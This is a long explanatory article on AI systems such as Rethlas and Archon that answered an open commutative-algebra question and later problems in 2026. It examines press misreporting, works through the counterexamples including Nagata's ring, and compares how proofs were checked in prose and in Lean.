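Four outlets correctly reported that the answer was negative. ScienceBlogs and Vozpópuli wrote of a counterexample, and Vozpópuli also explained that a ring can satisfy the weaker condition and fail the stronger one. AcademicJobs wrote that the system had disproved the conjecture. NDTV used the odd phrase "disproved the initial assumption".

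### Eighty hours for what?

Ju and colleagues report that Archon ran for 80 hours on the formalization. The Independent, TechRadar and Gupta reported this as the time the AI needed to solve the problem, and AcademicJobs wrote that both agents ran for 80 hours. NDTV and Vozpópuli attributed the 80 hours to the formal verification, as the paper does.

No reporter could have given the correct time for the search, because the version of 4 April does not include the figure of 45 minutes or any other estimate of how long Rethlas ran. The reports that merged the two stages made the AI look about 100 times slower at finding the idea than it was. They also hid the most surprising fact about the timing, that writing the proof out for a computer took much longer than discovering it.

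Press coverage exaggerated the system's general speed. The Independent reported that it could do mathematical tasks "faster than any human", and TechRadar repeated the phrase. Ju and colleagues write that Rethlas is significantly faster than human mathematicians, but they go on to compare it with someone "unfamiliar with the relevant literature". They did not time any mathematician on the problem. An expert on formal fibres who came across Anderson's question might have answered it in less than 45 minutes.

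### Oversight, input and intervention

The three headlines in The Independent make different claims. "Without human oversight" is wrong by the team's own account, because people reviewed the short Lean specification. "Without human input" is also wrong, because people supplied the question and some of the papers. "Without human intervention" is closest to the source, omitting only the word "essentially".

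Most headlines left out the word "essentially", but nearly all the articles quote the sentence from the conclusion that contains it. TechRadar, whose report was otherwise one of the less careful ones, included the word in its headline. The Independent wrote that the AI worked "without any human intervention" and quoted the researchers' weaker claim in the next paragraph. Peking University reposted The Independent's text, and so published a stronger claim than its own researchers had made.

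NDTV and Vozpópuli went further and explained the exception, which was that people had downloaded files the system could not get for itself. Vozpópuli concluded that an organization that wants to use such a system has to arrange its access to restricted documents. None of these reports mentions that the prompt told Rethlas which answer to prove, although the paper prints the prompt in an appendix. Vozpópuli's headline, which says Chinese AI is "no longer just answering prompts", could mislead readers about the prompt's role.

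The table compares the reports on these three points.

| | Answer to the question | What took 80 hours | Human role |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Independent | not given | solving the problem | none, then "essentially" none in a quotation |
| TechRadar | not given | the whole process | "essentially" none |
| Gupta | not given | solving the problem | "essentially" none, in a quotation |
| NDTV | no | formal verification | downloading files |
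| ScienceBlogs | no, by a counterexample | not mentioned | none in finding the counterexample |
| Vozpópuli | no, by a counterexample | formalization | downloading files |
| AcademicJobs | no | the work of both agents | no mathematical input |
| Castelvecchi | not given | not mentioned | not discussed |

### How Chinese was the AI?

Almost every headline called the system Chinese. The team, the two agents and the search engines Matlas and LeanSearch are Chinese, but the language models behind them are American: OpenAI's GPT-5.4, Anthropic's Claude and, for occasional suggestions, Google's Gemini.

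Ju and colleagues name the American products they used, but only in the technical description and the paragraph on costs. The abstract and conclusion mention Rethlas, Archon, Matlas and LeanSearch but no language model. The Independent and TechRadar mention the same four and none of the American products. NDTV mentions Google's Gemini Deep Think, but as an example of recent progress elsewhere. Vozpópuli lists the three Claude Code subscriptions among the costs without explaining that Claude wrote the Lean code.

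The omission matters to anyone who reads the story as news about competition between countries. The result is good evidence that a Chinese university can build effective research tools around a language model, but it shows little about how strong Chinese models are, because the team did not use one for either main task.

### How much did the problem matter?

Few people are known to have worked on the problem, although "decade-old" suggests ten years of failed attempts and Jo24 wrote that it had baffled scientists for years. According to Vozpópuli, which refers to the question-and-answer site MathOverflow, mathematicians online had pointed out that a question can stay open for a decade without being famous or widely studied. TechRadar also called the problem relatively obscure, but reasoned that this "makes the AI's achievement noteworthy". If anything, obscurity makes the achievement less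 noteworthy, because a question that few experts have tried may be easy to answer.

The Independent, TechRadar and NDTV quote nobody outside the team, so their readers had only the team's view of the work's value. Castelvecchi did interview outsiders, though about AI in mathematics generally. One of them, Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto, was relatively unimpressed by AI's results up to then and critical of the hype, but thought the sceptics were wrong about its potential. Castelvecchi calls the Peking University result "the solution of an algebra problem" and cites it to show how researchers can use Lean to check an AI's proof, which is a fair description of the result's main interest.

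### What "not peer reviewed" means here

The Independent and NDTV note that the paper had not been peer-reviewed. TechRadar says that "independent verification is still pending", but this was already untrue of the theorem when TechRadar published it.

In peer review, a journal sends a paper to a few specialists, who judge whether the results are correct, new and worth publishing. These referees read the proofs but do not normally check every line, and they are short of time. Castelvecchi reports that AI-generated papers are adding to their workload, and Lauren Williams of Harvard University explains that a mistake in a convincing AI-written argument can take a long time to find. In May, it was still unclear whether some of the AI answers to the First Proof questions from February were right.

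Rethlas's proof on its own would have been in the same position. But Lean had checked every step of Archon's version before the paper came out, and the team released the code with the paper, so anyone could have repeated the check before the first news reports. A referee checking correctness would have had little to do beyond reading the 30-line specification.

The Independent, TechRadar and the Bangkok Post all used some form of the phrase "verify its own findings", which made it sound as if the system had marked its own work. Under the ScienceBlogs post, a reader asked whether the two computers knew each other and were doing each other a favour. Another raised common-cause failure, in which one bug can disable two control systems that monitor each other unless they are programmed differently. This is a reasonable worry about Rethlas, whose writing and checking agents both used GPT-5.4,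 but it does not apply to Lean, which is not a language model. The blog had added to the confusion by crediting the verification to Matlas, a search engine that does no verification.

Review would still be useful for other parts of the paper, because a specialist could say whether anyone had answered the question before and how interesting the answer is. They would probably also have objected to the word "conjecture".

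The April reports described the whole result as "not peer reviewed". That caveat matters most for the running time, the cost and the lack of human help, because Lean cannot confirm them and the team is the only source. Referees could have asked how much text the models processed and worked out the cost from that. The headlines led with the speed and the lack of human help, two claims that nobody outside the team had checked.

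## GPT-5.4 Pro's answer and Nagata's ring of 1962

The paper that reporters read in April 2026 contained one counterexample. A revised version contains a second, which came from the web version of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro. This second counterexample uses a ring that the Japanese algebraist Masayoshi Nagata published for a different purpose in his 1962 book *Local Rings*.

The Peking University team prints GPT-5.4 Pro's answer in Appendix D of its paper and calls it valid. The answer is not in the version of 4 April, only in the revised version, which cites papers from late May. The team links to the conversation, and the link's identifier begins with what looks like a time stamp for 20 May. By then Rethlas's proof had been public for more than six weeks, so GPT-5.4 Pro could in principle have found it online, but it did not copy Rethlas's ring.

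The team does not print GPT-5.4 Pro's prompt, which included Anderson's result on quotients. The answer ends with the statement that such a ring "does exist", which suggests that GPT-5.4 Pro received much the same text as Rethlas, including the instruction to prove that a counterexample exists.

### Power series with restricted coefficients

The example depends on a peculiarity of arithmetic in characteristic p, where p is a prime number and p copies of 1 add up to 0. There,

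(f + g)ᵖ = fᵖ + gᵖ,

because p divides all the other coefficients in the expansion. For p = 2, the expansion is f² + 2fg + g², and 2fg is 0.

Let k be the field of fractions of polynomials in infinitely many variables u₁, u₂, u₃, …, with coefficients in the integers modulo p. The p-th powers of elements of k form a smaller field, kᵖ, which contains u₁ᵖ but not u₁. Adding u₁, …, uₙ to kᵖ gives a field Lₙ between kᵖ and k. It contains the first n variables but only the p-th powers of the later ones.

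Write k⟦X, Y⟧ for the ring of power series in X and Y with coefficients in k. Nagata's ring, N for short, consists of the series whose coefficients all lie in a single Lₙ. Algebraists write it as kᵖ⟦X, Y⟧[k]. Every polynomial is in N because it has only finitely many coefficients. The series

φ = u₁X + u₂X² + u₃X³ + …

is not in N, since no Lₙ contains all the variables. If there were only finitely many variables, some Lₙ would be the whole of k, and N would be complete.

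GPT-5.4 Pro cites Nagata for the fact that N is a Noetherian local ring with completion k⟦X, Y⟧. One can also prove this with Heitmann's two conditions, which Jensen's construction relies on. N is local because a series in N with a nonzero constant term has an inverse with coefficients in the same Lₙ. The first condition holds because every power series differs from some polynomial only by terms of degree two or higher.

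For the second condition, suppose that

h = g₁t₁ + … + gᵣtᵣ,

where h and the g's are in N and the t's are any power series. The coefficients of h and the g's all lie in one Lₙ. Choose a basis of k as a vector space over Lₙ that includes 1, and replace each coefficient of the t's by its component along 1. Multiplying by the g's acts on each component separately, so the equation remains true, and the new t's are in N. Therefore h already lies in the ideal that the g's generate in N. Farley used the same device for polynomial rings.

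### The weak property

By the criterion in Farley's paper, N is weakly quasi-complete if every nonzero prime ideal of k⟦X, Y⟧ contains a nonzero element of N. If f is a nonzero element of such a prime, then fᵖ is also in the prime, and it is nonzero because k⟦X, Y⟧ is a domain. The power fᵖ is the sum of the p-th powers of the terms of f, so its coefficients are all in kᵖ and it is in N. For example, when p = 2, φ² = u₁²X² + u₂²X⁴ + u₃²X⁶ + ….

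Jensen's construction has to handle each nonzero prime of the completion separately, in a list of uncountably many tasks. In Nagata's ring, taking p-th powers handles all the primes at once. GPT-5.4 Pro also proves both directions of the criterion instead of citing Farley.

### A prime element that becomes a p-th power

For the bad quotient, let w = Y − φ and

a = wᵖ = Yᵖ − u₁ᵖXᵖ − u₂ᵖX²ᵖ − ….

The series φ is not in N, so w is not either, but a is. The main step is to show that the only multiples of w that lie in N are the products of a with elements of N.

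Let F be a multiple of w in N, with coefficients in Lₙ. Weierstrass division, the counterpart of long division for power series, gives

F = Qa + b₀ + b₁Y + … + bₚ₋₁Yᵖ⁻¹,

where Q and the b's have coefficients in Lₙ and the b's involve only X. Substituting φ for Y turns w into 0, and with it F and a. What remains is

b₀ + b₁φ + … + bₚ₋₁φᵖ⁻¹ = 0.

If the b's were not all zero, φ would be a root of a polynomial of degree less than p over the field E of fractions of power series in X with coefficients in Lₙ. Among the polynomials over E with root φ and leading coefficient 1, the one of lowest degree divides Zᵖ − φᵖ, because φᵖ is in E. Since Zᵖ − φᵖ equals (Z − φ)ᵖ, this polynomial is (Z − φ)ʲ for some j between 1 and p − 1. Its coefficient of Zʲ⁻¹ is −jφ, and j has an inverse modulo p, so φ is in E. But a power series in E has all its coefficients in Lₙ, and φ has the coefficient uₙ₊₁, which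 is not in Lₙ. This contradiction shows that the b's are all zero and F = Qa.

The ideal generated by w in k⟦X, Y⟧ is prime, because substituting φ for Y identifies the quotient with the ring of power series in X. This ideal intersects N in aN, so a is a prime element of N, although it is the p-th power of w in the completion. The quotient N/aN is therefore a one-dimensional domain, but the image of w in its completion is nonzero and has p-th power zero. By Anderson's result on one-dimensional domains, N/aN is not weakly quasi-complete, so N is not quasi-complete.

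GPT-5.4 Pro's answer ends slightly differently. In the completion of N/aN, w generates a nonzero prime ideal that contains no nonzero element of N/aN. The easier half of the criterion then rules out the weak property.

The looped curve y² = x²(1 + x) fails for a similar reason. Its equation splits into two different factors in the completion, while the element a splits into p identical factors.

Because N is explicit, one can also write down a sequence of ideals that violates the strong condition. Let m be the maximal ideal of N, and let Iₙ be the ideal generated by mⁿ and

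Y − u₁X − u₂X² − … − uₙ₋₁Xⁿ⁻¹.

These ideals decrease, and any element in all of them is arbitrarily close to multiples of w, so it is a multiple of w. The intersection is therefore aN. Since a has no terms of degree less than p, it lies in m². The strong condition would then require some Iₙ to lie in m², but none does, because the generator above begins with terms of degree one.

### Three rings with the same completion

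Nagata's ring N contains the ring of polynomials in X and Y over k, localized at the origin, and lies inside k⟦X, Y⟧. All three rings have the same completion. The smallest has neither property, as Anderson had already proved for countable fields such as this k. N has only the weak property. The largest is complete and has both. Anderson's chapter discusses the smallest and largest rings.

### The two counterexamples compared

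| | Rethlas's ring | Nagata's ring |
|---|---|---|
| Description | A theorem guarantees that it exists. | A rule for coefficients defines it. |
| Characteristic | 0 | any prime p |
| Completion | power series in x, y and z with x² = yz, not a UFD | power series in X and Y, a UFD |
| Source of the weak property | The construction adds an element of every nonzero prime of the completion. | The ring contains the p-th power of every series. |
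| Prime that leads to the bad quotient | (x, y), which is not principal | (w), which is principal |
| Earlier publication | none known to the team | 1962 |

Both proofs use a weakly quasi-complete ring with a quotient that is not weakly quasi-complete, and both get this quotient by dividing the ring by its intersection with a height-one prime of its completion. A single element a generates the intersection, but in the completion a generates a smaller ideal than the prime. Rethlas ensured this by choosing a prime that is not principal, which is possible only if the completion is not a UFD. Nagata's ring shows that this choice was not necessary, because its prime is principal but no element of the ring generates it.

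An example like Rethlas's is still needed for rings containing the rational numbers. The chatbot's argument for the weak property relies on the p-th power of a sum being the sum of the p-th powers, which is false in characteristic zero. Jensen's corollary could not have produced Nagata's ring, because it requires the completion to have as many elements as its residue field, and k⟦X, Y⟧ is uncountable while its residue field k is countable.

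Nagata's ring would probably have been much easier to formalize, because the proof that uses it does not need Jensen's construction, which takes up most of Archon's code. It would have been the better starting point for anyone who wanted only a computer-checked answer to Anderson's question. The team reports no Lean version of GPT-5.4 Pro's proof.

The team believes that Rethlas's counterexample is new, which is a modest claim because Jensen's corollary had implied since 2006 that such a ring exists. Rethlas contributed the choice of completion and the connection with Anderson's question. GPT-5.4 Pro similarly contributed an argument that Nagata's ring answers the 2014 question. In their paper dated 29 May, Jiang and colleagues give only Rethlas's ring in their solution to Problem 8a, which does not mention that an older example was available.

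### What Nagata wanted the ring for

According to the team's note on the chatbot's answer, Nagata used the ring as a step towards a one-dimensional local domain whose integral closure is not a finite module. The integral closure of a domain consists of all fractions of its elements that satisfy a polynomial equation with leading coefficient 1 and the other coefficients in the domain. It is a finite module if one can get all these fractions from a finite list of them by multiplying by elements of the domain and adding the results.

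The bad quotient N/aN is itself a domain of this kind. For every n it has the fraction

(Y − u₁X − … − uₙXⁿ)/Xⁿ⁺¹.

The fraction's p-th power is uₙ₊₁ᵖ + uₙ₊₂ᵖXᵖ + …, which comes from an element of N, so the fraction belongs to the integral closure. The denominators involve ever higher powers of X, and no finite list covers them all. Nagata's problem and Anderson's question therefore lead to the same sort of quotient, although this isn't apparent from their wording.

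### How hard was the question?

When Anderson asked his question in 2014, a ring that answers it had been in print for 52 years. Finding the answer required connecting work on decreasing sequences of ideals with work on badly behaved completions, but no new object or technique. Anderson's own chapter contained the criterion that connects them. Given that criterion and Nagata's ring, the weak property takes two lines to prove.

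No algebraist outside the team appears to have published a view on how hard the question was. Jiang and colleagues do not report what Shiji Lyu, who verified Rethlas's proof, thought of the problem. ScienceBlogs called the counterexample remarkable because a machine had found it, not because the question was hard.

The indirect evidence suggests that Problem 8a stayed open more from neglect than from difficulty. Farley quickly settled the other half of Problem 8 in a three-page note, but there is no comparable record of partial results or failed attempts on Problem 8a. Still, the answer can't have been obvious, since Anderson had collected fifteen equivalent forms of quasi-completeness without finding an example, and Farley worked with the same criterion that both counterexamples use.

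GPT-5.4 Pro's success adds less to this evidence than one might expect. The prompt probably told it which answer to prove, and nobody has said how many attempts it needed. A single published conversation doesn't show how reliably it can solve the problem, since a chatbot that succeeds once in ten attempts would sometimes succeed on the first. GPT-5.4 Pro may also have remembered Nagata's ring from its training. The hard part would then have been recognizing that the ring was relevant, which is much easier than solving the problem without ever having seen the ring.

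### How much did Rethlas's design matter?

The team gives Matlas much of the credit and writes that combining the two fields would typically require experts from each. GPT-5.4 Pro combined two fields without Matlas or Rethlas's seven skills, so neither was needed to answer Anderson's question, at least once someone had supplied the direction.

Matlas may still have been necessary for the proof that Rethlas found. Jensen's corollary is a technical result in a specialized paper, and a language model is less likely to remember it than a classic example from a textbook. But a search engine also influences which proofs an agent finds. Matlas returned recent work on formal fibres, which Rethlas followed to Jensen's corollary. A system that relied less on Matlas might have reached the simpler example first.

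The two runs are not a controlled comparison. Rethlas used GPT-5.4, not GPT-5.4 Pro, and the team points out that the web version of GPT-5.4 Pro is itself an agentic system. It may have searched the web or used more computing power than Rethlas did. The team has also reported that the later GPT-5.5 Pro failed on the question about algebraic groups, a case that favours Rethlas.

The team could measure what Matlas and the skills each contributed by giving GPT-5.4 the same prompt in four setups: with web search alone, with Matlas added, with the skills added, and with both added. Twenty runs of each, at 45 minutes a run, would take 60 hours, less than Archon needed for the formalization. Repeating the experiment with Anderson's original wording would show how much being given the answer helped the models.

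## Later work with Rethlas, and AI mathematics by December 2026

Anderson's question was one of many problems that people gave Rethlas in 2026. The papers on the other results report no Lean proofs, so confidence in those results depends on the mathematicians who read the papers.

### Problems from published lists

In May, Jiang and colleagues published Rethlas's answers to eight problems. Six come from the list by Cahen and colleagues and two from a survey by Erman and Sam.

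| Problem | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 4a(i), 4a(ii) | Do two finiteness properties carry over from certain rings to larger rings built from them and a group? | no to both |
| 8a | Is every weakly quasi-complete Noetherian local ring quasi-complete? | no |
| 21 | Do the polynomials that map a domain to itself always form a "biring", a ring with a certain extra structure? | no |
| 35 | Does a condition on the ideals of an "almost GCD" domain force another finiteness property? | yes |
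| 37b | Does a particular non-Noetherian UFD stay well behaved in dimension after localization? | yes |
| Erman and Sam, 6.1 and 6.2 | Does every table of numbers of a certain kind come from a module over one of certain rings? | no to both |

Jiang and colleagues say Rethlas produced the proofs without human intervention, though people chose the problems and checked the results. One example settles both parts of Problem 4a, so the eight answers contain fewer than eight ideas.

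The example starts from a known UFD in which 2 = 0. This ring has an ideal (a₁, …, aₘ) whose relations, the lists ξ₁, …, ξₘ with a₁ξ₁ + … + aₘξₘ = 0, have no finite set of generators. Rethlas adds elements g₁, …, gₘ that commute and have square 1. If εᵢ = gᵢ + 1, then εᵢ² = 1 + 2gᵢ + 1 = 0. For m = 2,

(a₁ε₁ + a₂ε₂)(ξ₁ε₂ + ξ₂ε₁) = (a₁ξ₁ + a₂ξ₂)ε₁ε₂,

which is zero exactly when ξ₁, ξ₂ is a relation. (In a UFD such an ideal needs at least three generators, but the calculation is similar.) The elements that give 0 when multiplied by a₁ε₁ + … + aₘεₘ therefore include a copy of all the relations, and no finite list generates them. Both properties in Problem 4a require a finite list.

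Also in May, Dou and Jin (2026), in *Degenerate constants in degree inequalities for Sobolev circle maps*, answered two questions that the analyst Haïm Brezis had first raised in 2006. They concern the degree of a continuous map f from the unit circle to itself, which is the number of times f(x) goes round as x goes round once. Let I_δ(f) be the integral of 1/|x − y|² over all pairs of points x and y for which f(x) and f(y) are at least δ apart. There was already a theorem that

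|deg f| ≤ C · I_√3(f),

with the same constant C for every f. For smaller δ the integral includes more pairs and can become enormous, so Brezis asked whether |deg f| is at most a constant times δ · I_δ(f).

Rethlas proved that it is by applying the known theorem to a power of f. The map fⁿ has degree n · deg f, and raising points of the circle to the n-th power multiplies the angles between them by n. A distance of √3 corresponds to an angle of 120°. If δ corresponds to an angle α, let n be the largest whole number with nα ≤ 120°. Points less than δ apart are then still less than √3 apart after taking n-th powers. Every pair that counts towards I_√3(fⁿ) therefore counts towards I_δ(f), and

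n · |deg f| ≤ C · I_√3(fⁿ) ≤ C · I_δ(f).

Dividing by n gives the result, since 1/n is at most a constant times δ. The answer to the other question, about a related integral, is yes. Its proof is similar but averages over all powers of f. Dou and Jin checked both proofs, which are short enough that an error would be hard to miss.

### Looking for the right statement

Pan and Yu (2026) used Rethlas while still working out what to prove in *Lift-independence problem in the p-adic Simpson correspondence for curves*. They study Higgs bundles on a curve of genus g ≥ 2. A Higgs bundle of rank r attaches an r-dimensional vector space to each point of the curve and comes with a map θ, the Higgs field, which acts on these spaces somewhat like a matrix. The p-adic Simpson correspondence translates Higgs bundles into bundles of another kind, but the translation depends on an auxiliary choice called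 a lifting. If θ = 0, the choice makes no difference. Pan and Yu wanted to know whether this is the only such case.

According to Ju and colleagues, mathematicians first replaced independence of the lifting with a weaker condition that is easier to calculate with. They conjectured that this condition forces θ to be 0 if the bundle is semistable (a standard balance condition), some power of θ is 0, and g is much larger than r. Rethlas proved the conjecture without assuming that some power of θ is 0, and replaced "much larger" with the explicit bound g ≥ r² + 1.

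The mathematicians then asked whether the condition on g was necessary. Rethlas found several counterexamples where the condition fails, including one with g = 2 and r = 36. That one comes from a solution to Prill's problem, a question about complex curves that has no obvious connection with p-adic bundles. Ju and colleagues think it might have taken mathematicians years to find.

By September, Pan and Yu had improved their results. They now prove that θ = 0 whenever r ≤ √g + 1, so a genus of 81 is enough for rank 10, whereas the earlier bound required 101. They also construct a counterexample of rank g + 1 for every g ≥ 2. In genus 2, the theorem covers ranks 1 and 2, and there is a counterexample of rank 3, far below 36. The example of rank 36 is still of interest because no power of its Higgs field is 0. Pan and Yu describe Rethlas as an auxiliary tool for exploration, proof search and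 exposition, and say they verified its suggestions independently. They don't specify which of the later improvements it contributed.

### Brian Conrad's question about algebraic groups

An algebraic group over a field k is, here, a group of matrices defined by polynomial equations with coefficients in k. A one-parameter subgroup λ assigns a matrix λ(t) in the group to each nonzero t, so that λ(st) = λ(s)λ(t). One example sends t to the diagonal matrix with entries t² and t⁵. Two one-parameter subgroups λ and μ are conjugate over k if μ(t) = gλ(t)g⁻¹ for some g in the group with entries in k. According to Liu, the algebraist Brian Conrad suggested the question of whether λ and μ must already be conjugate over k if they become conjugate when g may have entries in a larger field K.

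For the group of all invertible matrices, the answer is yes. Conjugation over k can make any one-parameter subgroup λ diagonal and put its exponents in decreasing order. The sorted exponents determine λ up to conjugation, and they stay the same over a larger field.

Experts also knew the answer for perfect fields. These include all fields of characteristic zero, and the fields of characteristic p in which every element has a p-th root. The remaining difficulty was with imperfect fields, such as the field k in Nagata's ring, which has no p-th root of u₁. Ju and colleagues know of no earlier record of the general question. They asked Rethlas for a proof or a counterexample and allowed it to assume the answer for perfect fields. (Liu's later summary says that Rethlas received only the statement.)

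Rethlas proved in 44 minutes that the answer is yes, with GPT-5.5 writing the proof and GPT-5.4 checking it. It first looked for a counterexample, but stopped after finding nothing in the literature and working out that the statement held for one small group. It then drafted two plans and dropped one because a step might have had a gap.

The proof first divides the group by its largest normal subgroup built up from copies of the additive group of k. Rethlas shows that an answer for the quotient carries over to the original group. In the quotient, conjugation over k moves λ and μ into a fixed group of commuting matrices that can all be made diagonal at once. The Weyl group, a finite group of symmetries, replaces the reordering of exponents, and a region called the dominant chamber replaces the sorted lists. Each one-parameter subgroup has exactly one sorted form. A larger field may allow more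 symmetries, but anything sorted over k is still sorted there, so if the sorted forms of λ and μ are conjugate over K, they are equal.

This last step needs the theorem that Rethlas cited incorrectly. Liu traces the mistake to the rule that Rethlas must quote every cited theorem in full, which would have meant copying text from a copyrighted book. Ju and colleagues say that Rethlas could not download the book.

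The written proof also covers less than the question. It treats only algebraic extensions, in which every element of K satisfies a polynomial equation over k, whereas Ju and colleagues state the result for any larger field. This gap is easy to fill because the suitable matrices g are the solutions of polynomial equations over k, and if such equations have a solution in some larger field, they also have one in an algebraic extension.

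### Where GPT-5.5 Pro went wrong

Ju and colleagues gave the same task to the web version of GPT-5.5 Pro, which also answered yes but gave a wrong proof. The proof was meant to reduce the whole question to perfect fields. Adding enough p-th roots to k produces a perfect field, over which a suitable g exists by assumption. The entries of this g already lie in a field E obtained from k by adding finitely many such roots. The proof then concluded that the equations for g must also have a solution in k, on the grounds that their solutions form a torsor (a copy of a group without a chosen identity element) and that, for smooth groups, torsors over k correspond exactly to torsors over E.

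Ju and colleagues point out that this correspondence fails. For a small example, let k be the field of fractions of polynomials in a, with coefficients in the integers modulo 2, and consider

x + ax² + y² = 1/a.

If E contains √a, then x = 1/a and y = 1/√a is a solution in E, because the left-hand side is 1/a + 1/a + 1/a and two of the terms cancel.

The equation has no solution in k. To see this, expand x and y in descending powers of a. If either had a term of degree zero or higher, the left-hand side would too, since y² has even degree, ax² has odd degree, and x cannot cancel whichever has the higher degree. So x and y contain only negative powers of a. Let e be the coefficient of 1/a in x. The coefficient of 1/a is then e + e² on the left, which is 0 whether e is 0 or 1, but it is 1 on the right.

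The solutions of x + ax² + y² = 0 form a smooth group under addition, and the solutions of the original equation are a torsor for it. Algebraists call such a group wound because it contains no copy of the additive group of k. Rethlas's first step removes the copies of the additive group, and a separate lemma deals with what Rethlas called the "wound unipotent case".

GPT-5.5 Pro failed again in a second conversation, in which it received the easier cases first. Rethlas with the older GPT-5.4 produced a solution that Ju and colleagues call plausible overall. This suggests that the way Rethlas works helped with this problem, but Ju and colleagues chose the problem themselves and don't report how many runs they made or how much computing each system used. A chatbot of the same kind succeeded on Anderson's question. One could test part of the explanation by checking whether Rethlas's verification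 agent catches the false claim in GPT-5.5 Pro's proof.

### Matroids, and the systems that followed

On 13 July 2026, Rethlas disproved a 2017 conjecture about matroids. A matroid records which subsets of a collection, such as a list of vectors, are independent. Each matroid has a Kazhdan–Lusztig polynomial, and the conjecture was that all the polynomial's zeros are real. The prompt was to "prove or disprove" a version of this, so Rethlas had to determine whether it was true, unlike in the recorded run on Anderson's question. Using GPT-5.6 Sol, it found a counterexample in 4 hours and 59 minutes. Cheng and Liu (2026) report in *Kazhdan-Lusztig polynomials of matroids need not be unimodal* that GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra did not finish the problem in two prompts.

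The human authors turned the example into a general method and used it to find matroids whose polynomials are not even unimodal, meaning that the coefficients fall and later rise again. This also refuted a 2016 conjecture. Liu notes that Rethlas did not generalize its construction or connect it to the 2016 conjecture. The counterexamples are exceptional in one sense, since *Unimodality of Kazhdan–Lusztig polynomials of sparse paving matroids* (2026) proves unimodality for a family that contains, on a logarithmic scale, almost all matroids.

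Liu also credits Rethlas with an automated proof of the Manin constant conjecture, a problem about elliptic curves that had been open for over 55 years. That run used GPT-6 Astra as the model and a stricter checker, OSVerify, in place of the usual verification agent. Without Rethlas, GPT-6 Astra needed many rounds of human guidance.

For longer proofs the team built Danus, which runs several Rethlas agents in parallel and stores each accepted lemma in a shared graph. In one run, on a matroid problem that Rethlas had failed to solve, Danus accepted 3,157 statements over about five days, and the final theorem needed 499 of them. Danus's successor, Pharos, took just under 20 hours to find a new algebraic proof of the Hartshorne conjecture, which mathematicians had proved long before by other means. The proof needed only 4 of the 273 statements Pharos accepted, but they were much more substantial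 than those in Danus.

Many of the known users are connected with the team. Dou and Jin work at Peking University, one of Pan's advisers is a co-author of the paper on Rethlas, and Yu is a co-author of the paper by Jiang and colleagues. Alec Shelley and Henry Bosch, who used Pharos, are not among the developers. They wanted a common framework for two problems, one about networks of shortest paths and one about a kind of billiards. Bosch suggested that such a framework might exist, and Pharos found the definition that made it work. Shelley and Bosch then spent several days simplifying the proof with Claude.

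### Other systems of early 2026

Like Anderson's question, Fel's conjecture was an open problem that had been both solved and formalized by an AI, AxiomProver in this case, by April 2026. The conjecture concerns numerical semigroups, which are sets of whole numbers closed under addition, such as the amounts one can pay with coins of certain values.

| System | Task | What people supplied | How the proof was checked |
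|---|---|---|---|
| Aletheia | solving four Erdős problems | a database of 700 problems | a language model reviewed proofs in prose |
| AxiomProver | solving and formalizing Fel's conjecture | the conjecture | Lean |
| Gauss | formalizing proofs about sphere packing | the proofs and, for dimension 8, a detailed plan | Lean |
| Rethlas and Archon | answering Anderson's question and formalizing the answer | the question, its direction, two known results and some papers | a language model, then Lean |

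Gauss produced the largest formalization, roughly 200,000 lines of Lean that verify existing proofs by mathematicians of the densest way to pack equal balls in dimensions 8 and 24. Aletheia's task was closer to that of Rethlas, and both systems wrote in prose rather than Lean.

The difference in checking matters more as proofs get longer. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) warns that agents like Rethlas and Aletheia are prone to leaving subtle gaps when they assess their own long proofs. *Turing Agent* (2026) also distinguishes formal checking from the language-model review that Danus relies on.

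### From unit distances to the Riemann hypothesis

Within months, AI had settled much more famous problems than Anderson's. In May, an internal OpenAI model disproved Erdős's conjecture on how often the same distance can occur among n points in the plane. Nine mathematicians verified and explained the argument. In July, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used Claude to disprove the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions three and higher. The counterexample is an explicit polynomial map, which others confirmed in the proof checker Isabelle within a day. In August, OpenAI released solutions to ten open problems, all with Lean proofs.

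In October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts from about 4,000 attempted problems. Within days it withdrew three because of a sign error and revised fourteen. OSVerify examined eleven OpenAI preprints and found a nontrivial mistake in each, according to Liu, although the main conclusions still held.

Lean prevents errors of this kind, but not disputes about what a theorem means. In September, OpenAI proved that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations can become infinite in finite time if an external force acts on the fluid. The Lean proof has about 230,000 lines. Critics questioned whether its formal statement matches the informal one, and readers of Archon's 30-line specification have to answer the same question.

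According to Liu, Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November, found with Claude, and said the method extends to a generalized version. The hypothesis, from 1859, locates the zeros of a function that governs how the prime numbers are distributed. Instead of a conventional paper, the proof came as a short explanatory note and about 17 million lines of Lean, too many for any group of referees to read.

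The proof is almost 900 times as long as Archon's 19,448 lines. But line count is only a rough guide to how hard a theorem is, because it also depends on how concise the proof is and how much of the necessary theory Mathlib already contains.
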